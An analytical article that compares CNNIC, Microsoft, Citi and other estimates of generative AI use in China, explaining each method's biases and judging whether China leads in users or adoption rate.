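Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people aged 15 to 64 in China used generative AI in the second half of 2025, when CNNIC put the share at 42.8% of the whole population. Microsoft's estimates cover 147 economies and rely on data from Windows computers instead of interviews. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put China at 16.4% for the first quarter of 2026, level with Guatemala and Peru and behind more than 60 other economies.

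### The same ages at the same date

Microsoft leaves out children under 15 and people aged 65 or older, who use AI less than average. A fair comparison therefore needs CNNIC's rate for people aged 15 to 64. CNNIC doesn't publish one, but its December age groups allow a rough estimate.

| Age | AI users, December 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 57 million | Five of the 14 years of age in CNNIC's youngest group, which had 159 million users |
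| 20–59 | 412 million | CNNIC's age shares |
| 60–64 | 15 million | Half of the 31 million users aged 60 or older |
| 15–64 | 484 million | Sum of the above |

China has about 975 million people in this age range. *Measuring AI Diffusion*, a paper by Microsoft researchers (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), implies this total by equating 20% of the group with just over 195 million people. Dividing 484 million by 975 million gives about 50%.

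The two assumptions have little effect on the result. The rate would be 48% if none of the older users were under 65, and 54% if all of them were and nearly all of China's roughly 80 million people aged 15 to 19 used AI. CNNIC's survey therefore implies that about half of working-age people, or 484 million, used AI in late 2025, three times Microsoft's figure of 159 million.

### How Microsoft makes its estimate

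Misra and colleagues multiply three numbers for each country:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

The first number comes from diagnostic data that Windows computers send to Microsoft unless the owner opts out. The researchers count the users who visited any of 19 AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They exclude people with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month, because someone who rarely uses a computer probably uses AI on another device. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that this threshold applies to all activity, not to time spent on AI. A person who meets the threshold counts as an AI user after a single visit to ChatGPT.

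In some countries few people share their data. If a country's opt-in rate is below the world average, the researchers mix its own result with the global one:

adjusted rate = own rate × (*a*/*A*) + global rate × (1 − *a*/*A*)

Here *a* is the country's opt-in rate and *A* is the average. If a country's opt-in rate is half the average, its adjusted figure gives equal weight to its own figure and the world's.

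The second number adjusts for people without a computer. Microsoft estimates how many PCs and tablets a country has per working-age person, then rescales the result so that the country with the fewest gets 0.1 and one near the top gets 1. The third number accounts for phone use. It is the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic from the analytics company StatCounter, and the researchers assume that AI use follows the same ratio. Finally, they subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both kinds of device.

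If 40% of a country's Windows users visit AI tools and its device factor is 0.25, the desktop share is 10%. If mobile traffic is 0.8 times desktop traffic, the mobile share is 8%. The expected overlap is 10% of 8%, or 0.8%, so the final figure is 17.2%.

Microsoft does not observe AI use on phones, so its estimate would hardly change if 100 million people started using a chatbot only on their phones.

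### Why the estimate is too low for China

That weakness is worse in China than in most countries because so much Chinese AI use takes place in phone apps. In CNNIC's December survey, standalone apps were far more common than websites or desktop programs.

The list of tools is also incomplete. It includes DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen but not Tencent's Yuanbao, Moonshot AI's Kimi or Doubao, the most popular AI app in China. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the figures exclude AI features inside other software. This can't explain much of the gap, since at most 84 million of the users CNNIC counted relied on something other than a standalone app.

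Microsoft found that China's share rose by 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, the smallest rise of all 147 economies. That quarter included the Spring Festival promotions, when Analysys recorded its largest monthly rise in AI app users. Xsignal attributed 88.7% of the net growth of China's 50 largest AI apps in the first half of 2026 to Doubao and Qwen (虎嗅网, *Xsignal发布2026年上半年全球AI应用发展分析报告*, 2026). A measure based on Windows computers that leaves out Doubao would miss most of that growth.

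The missing apps explain only part of the difference. By CNNIC's figures, about 319 million people had used DeepSeek by June 2025. Microsoft tracked DeepSeek, but its highest estimate for China that year was about 195 million users across all 19 tools. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from phone use or from limited data. Misra and colleagues warn that their records are limited in Russia, Iran and "partly China". They describe no correction specific to China, and their general mixing formula would pull the Chinese figure towards the global one if few Chinese users share their data.

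Microsoft may also count users over a shorter period. Its researchers select users month by month and plot the results as three-month averages, so the half-year figure is probably closer to a monthly average than to a count of everyone who used AI at least once in six months. But a shorter period wouldn't be enough to explain Microsoft's low estimate either, because QuestMobile's app records imply about 335 million monthly users in December 2025, more than twice Microsoft's 159 million.

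Misra and colleagues give two different figures for China in the same paper. Their country table lists 15.4% for the first half of 2025, but in the text they report a rise from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released its model in January. Both can be correct, because the table pools months of low and high use going back to late 2024, while the 20% is a three-month average from the end of the period.

The drop from 20% in mid-2025 to 16.3% for the following half-year is harder to explain, because CNNIC and QuestMobile both found growth in that period. People may have moved from DeepSeek, which Microsoft tracks, to Doubao, which it doesn't. By mid-2026 DeepSeek had about a third as many monthly users as Doubao.

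Microsoft's data, despite its faults, supports CNNIC's finding that AI use in China surged in early 2025. Microsoft found that use had grown about two and a half times by mid-2025, and CNNIC found that it had roughly doubled between December 2024 and June 2025. Microsoft used a completely different method and had no reason to favor the Chinese government, so the surge was real, even if CNNIC overstated its size by counting too many children.

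If Microsoft's figure for China is too low, its world average is too low as well. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of the world's roughly 5.3 billion working-age people used AI in late 2025, which happens to match its figure for China. If half of China's working-age people were users, the world figure would have been about 22%.

### Citi's survey and the problem with panels

The American bank Citi got a much higher figure by asking people directly. Its *AI Transition* (2026), published in April, reported a survey of 1,800 people in China. Nearly 70% said they used AI chatbots or agents every day, and average use was 49 minutes a day.

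These people can't be typical of China, or even of Chinese internet users. If 70% of the 1.125 billion people online used AI daily, that would be about 788 million people, far more than CNNIC counts as having used it even once in six months. QuestMobile found that users of AI-native apps spent about six minutes a day on them. Citi's figure may include computers as well as phones, and people are bad at judging their own screen time, but neither is likely to explain an eightfold difference.

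Chance doesn't explain the discrepancy, because a result of 70% from 1,800 people chosen at random would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The cause must be who answered the survey and how they answered.

Citi spread its sample across ages, genders and city tiers (the usual ranking of Chinese cities by size and wealth), so it probably included few villagers, if any. Nearly half of the respondents had tried foreign AI tools, which is remarkable given that ChatGPT isn't among the services permitted in China. Citi also found lower adoption among younger respondents, whereas CNNIC's figures show people in their twenties far ahead of everyone else. The likeliest reason is that the older respondents were unusually keen on technology, and so less typical of their age group than the younger respondents were of theirs.

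Commercial surveys often recruit from online panels, whose members have signed up to answer questions, usually for a small reward. Recruiting this way can raise the estimated share of people who use generative AI, even if every member answers honestly, and CNNIC's own figures show by how much.

| Group | Share using AI, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Whole population | 43% |
| Internet users | 53% |
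| Internet users aged 20–59 | 55% |
| Internet users aged 20–49 | 66% |

Leaving out people who are offline, under 20 or over 49 raises the rate by 23 points. A panel with too many graduates and city dwellers would give a higher figure still. Researchers can weight for age and sex but not easily for enthusiasm for new technology, and people who enjoy answering surveys on their phones probably enjoy trying new apps too. This may be why S&P Global's survey found that 89% of online adults in China had used AI in the past year.

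Citi in effect used a figure for the whole country. It estimated that AI saved its respondents 4.3% of their waking hours and reduced this to 1.8% for the economy as a whole, "adjusted for overall penetration". Dividing 1.8 by 4.3 gives 42%. This is so close to the 42.8% CNNIC had published two months earlier that Citi probably took the number from CNNIC, which would mean it is not an independent estimate.

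The survey is more useful for comparing people within the sample. Citi found that only a small minority spent several hours a day with AI. If one respondent in ten spent four hours, that group would account for 24 minutes of the 49-minute average. So even among these keen respondents, the typical person probably used AI for much less time than the average. Citi described adoption in China as broad but shallow.

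### How China compares with other countries

Microsoft's next edition, for the second quarter of 2026, came out on 21 September, eight days before CNNIC's announcement. The United States was at 33.0% and ranked 21st, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). South Korea was at 40.6% and Japan at 24.7%. *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026), from the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์, listed the ten highest rates.

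The next table compares these figures with those for China. Microsoft counts people aged 15 to 64 who used one of the AI tools it tracks.

| Place and source | People covered | Reference period | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, CNNIC | Whole population; survey from age six | Half-year to December 2025 | Used a generative AI product or service | 42.8% |
| China, CNNIC | Whole population | Mid-2026, probably the past half-year | Used generative AI | over 50% |
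| China, Microsoft | Ages 15–64 | Second half of 2025 | Used a tracked tool | 16.3% |
| China, Microsoft | Ages 15–64 | First quarter of 2026 | Used a tracked tool | 16.4% |
| China, Citi | 1,800 people, mixed ages and city tiers | Published April 2026 | Uses chatbots or agents daily | nearly 70% |
| China, S&P Global | Online adults | Past year, 2026 survey | Used AI | 89% |
| United Arab Emirates, อินโฟเควสท์ | Ages 15–64 | Second quarter of 2026 | Used a tracked tool | 73.3% |
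| Singapore, อินโฟเควสท์ | Ages 15–64 | Second quarter of 2026 | Used a tracked tool | 64.3% |
| France, อินโฟเควสท์ | Ages 15–64 | Second quarter of 2026 | Used a tracked tool | 49.6% |
| United Kingdom, อินโฟเควสท์ | Ages 15–64 | Second quarter of 2026 | Used a tracked tool | 43.7% |
| South Korea, IT之家 | Ages 15–64 | Second quarter of 2026 | Used a tracked tool | 40.6% |
| United States, IT之家 | Ages 15–64 | Second quarter of 2026 | Used a tracked tool | 33.0% |
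| Japan, IT之家 | Ages 15–64 | Second quarter of 2026 | Used a tracked tool | 24.7% |
| India, Microsoft | Ages 15–64 | First quarter of 2026 | Used a tracked tool | 17.6% |
| United States, Pew, cited by Misra and colleagues | Adults | Ever, as of early 2024 | Used ChatGPT | 23% |

IT之家 reported 70.1% for the United Arab Emirates, not 73.3%. Microsoft's figure for the previous quarter was also 70.1%, so IT之家 probably repeated the old number.

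Shares for China alone range from 16% to 89%, a wider spread than between the richest and poorest countries in most of Microsoft's list. Using different sources for China and the United States can make either country look far ahead. CNNIC's "over 50%" for China is well above Microsoft's 33.0% for the United States, but in Microsoft's data the American rate is about twice the Chinese one.

For the United States, the Pew Research Center's survey has a stronger method than Microsoft's because Pew recruits its panel at random from household addresses. But its 23% figure is more than two years old and covers people who had ever used ChatGPT, while CNNIC asks about use of any product in the past six months. Pew's survey is more useful for comparing age groups. Only 6% of Americans aged 65 or older had tried ChatGPT, so the steep decline with age isn't unique to China.

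Microsoft's figures are probably more reliable for rich countries than for China, because its list includes ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, and more people in rich countries have a computer. Xsignal found that AI use outside China grew both on websites and in apps during the first half of 2026, whereas growth in China was concentrated on phones.

Rankings also depend on the measure. Misra and colleagues note that Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis came top when the World Bank ranked countries by ChatGPT visits per internet user. A few heavy users can greatly raise a small country's position in such a ranking. The measure is not useful for China, where most people use other services.

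Adoption is also rising quickly in other countries. South Korea's rate rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later, and Japan's rose from 16.7% to 24.7%. Microsoft attributes part of the increase to models that handle Korean and Japanese better. In Japan, adoption sped up as successive models went from about 51% to over 90% on professional exams in Japanese. However, Microsoft also mentions new national policies there, and its data can't separate the two effects.

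### Whether China has the most users

China very probably has more AI users than any other country. The strongest evidence is QuestMobile's count of 499 million monthly users of AI-native apps in China, reported by TechNode, which doesn't rely on CNNIC or a survey. The United States has only about 340 million people. Even the lower figure of 436 million, which allows for people with two phones, is well above the population of every country except India and China.

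Microsoft's data, however, indicates that India overtook China in number of AI users in early 2026. India has about 990 million working-age people, slightly more than China, and Microsoft found that 17.6% of them used AI in the first quarter of 2026. That gives India about 174 million users and China about 160 million. On Microsoft's figures, China was still ahead in 2025, when Misra and colleagues called it the world's largest AI market.

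This is the best argument against the claim, but not a strong one, because it relies on Microsoft's figure for China, the one its method is least able to get right. Microsoft's figure for India is probably too low as well, since most Indians also go online by phone. But India would need four times as many users as Microsoft found to match CNNIC's 702 million. If CNNIC is right, Microsoft's figure for China is about a third of the true number. The error should be smaller for India, where ChatGPT and Gemini, both of which Microsoft tracks, are widely available.

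Xsignal's totals also suggest that China leads. Xsignal counted about 885 million AI app users in China in June 2026 and 2.0 billion in the rest of the world. India would need 44% of all users outside China to match China's total. The totals are high and may count one person several times, so 885 million is not a believable number of people. But China would still lead unless double counting was far more common there than elsewhere.

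The claim is most secure if it counts everyone who uses AI at least occasionally. It doesn't establish that China leads in total use. Xsignal put ChatGPT alone at 1.264 billion monthly users worldwide, and American or Indian users might well spend more time with AI than the six minutes a day that Chinese users spend on AI-native apps.

### Whether China has one of the highest rates

Because China has 1.4 billion people, it can have many generative AI users without a high rate of use. The evidence for a high rate is much weaker than the evidence for a large number of users.

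The choice of age range changes China's position in Microsoft's table for late 2025. China's 42.8% of the whole population would have ranked sixth, between France and Spain. Its estimated 50% of people aged 15 to 64 would have ranked third, behind only the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. If the age mix of users was the same in mid-2026, the later total of 702 million would mean that about 58% of working-age people used generative AI, which would again rank third.

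S&P Global's survey asked people in China, India and South Korea the same questions and offers some evidence that AI use is highest in China. Its sample of online adults was too keen on AI to give a reliable national rate for China, but a similar bias probably affected the results for the other two countries. Microsoft, however, estimates that South Korea's rate is more than twice China's.

Placing China third is problematic because it compares a telephone survey in China with computer records in all the other countries. A survey like CNNIC's in France or the United States would probably find more users than Microsoft does. How far China would fall in the ranking depends on how many more users such surveys would find.

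| Survey result elsewhere, compared with Microsoft's figure | China's rank, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| The same | 3rd |
| 1.25 times as high | 8th |
| 1.5 times as high | about 17th |
| Twice as high | about 34th |

The last row can't apply to the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, because their rates would exceed 100%, but it could apply to the countries below them. Microsoft (2026) put the United States' rate at 28.3% for late 2025. If an American survey like CNNIC's had found 57%, the United States would have been ahead of China.

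ChatGPT's user numbers give a rough idea of which row is right. Microsoft's worldwide rate of 18.8% for the second quarter of 2026 equals about a billion people, some 840 million of them outside China. Xsignal's figure of 1.264 billion ChatGPT users is 1.5 times that 840 million, and it leaves out people who used only Gemini or Copilot. But Xsignal's counts tend to be high. Its July figure for Doubao was 57% above Analysys's, and if its ChatGPT figure is inflated by as much, the ratio falls to about one. On this evidence, China could rank anywhere from third to about 17th.

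China's income level is another reason for caution. Misra and colleagues found that AI use was closely related to GDP per person, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). China's GDP per person was about $12,600, close to those of Kazakhstan, Mexico and Malaysia, where between 13% and 18% of working-age people used AI in the first half of 2025. Microsoft's estimate of 15.4% for China falls within that range. A rate of 50% half a year later would be far above what China's income would suggest.

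China might be an exception, given its free and heavily promoted apps and an internet penetration rate of at least 80%, and QuestMobile's records suggest that it is. If the 335 million monthly app users in December 2025 were all of working age, they would make up about 34% of China's working-age population, a higher rate than Microsoft gave for Germany or the United States. Correcting for second phones would reduce this to about 30%, still slightly above both. These figures count only monthly users of AI-native apps, so the comparison does not favour China.

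China's rate is therefore probably high for a country of its income and at least comparable with that of the United States. China would rank among the top three only if CNNIC's survey is right and surveys in other countries find no more users than Microsoft does. Those surveys would probably find more, because Microsoft can't observe phone use in those countries either.
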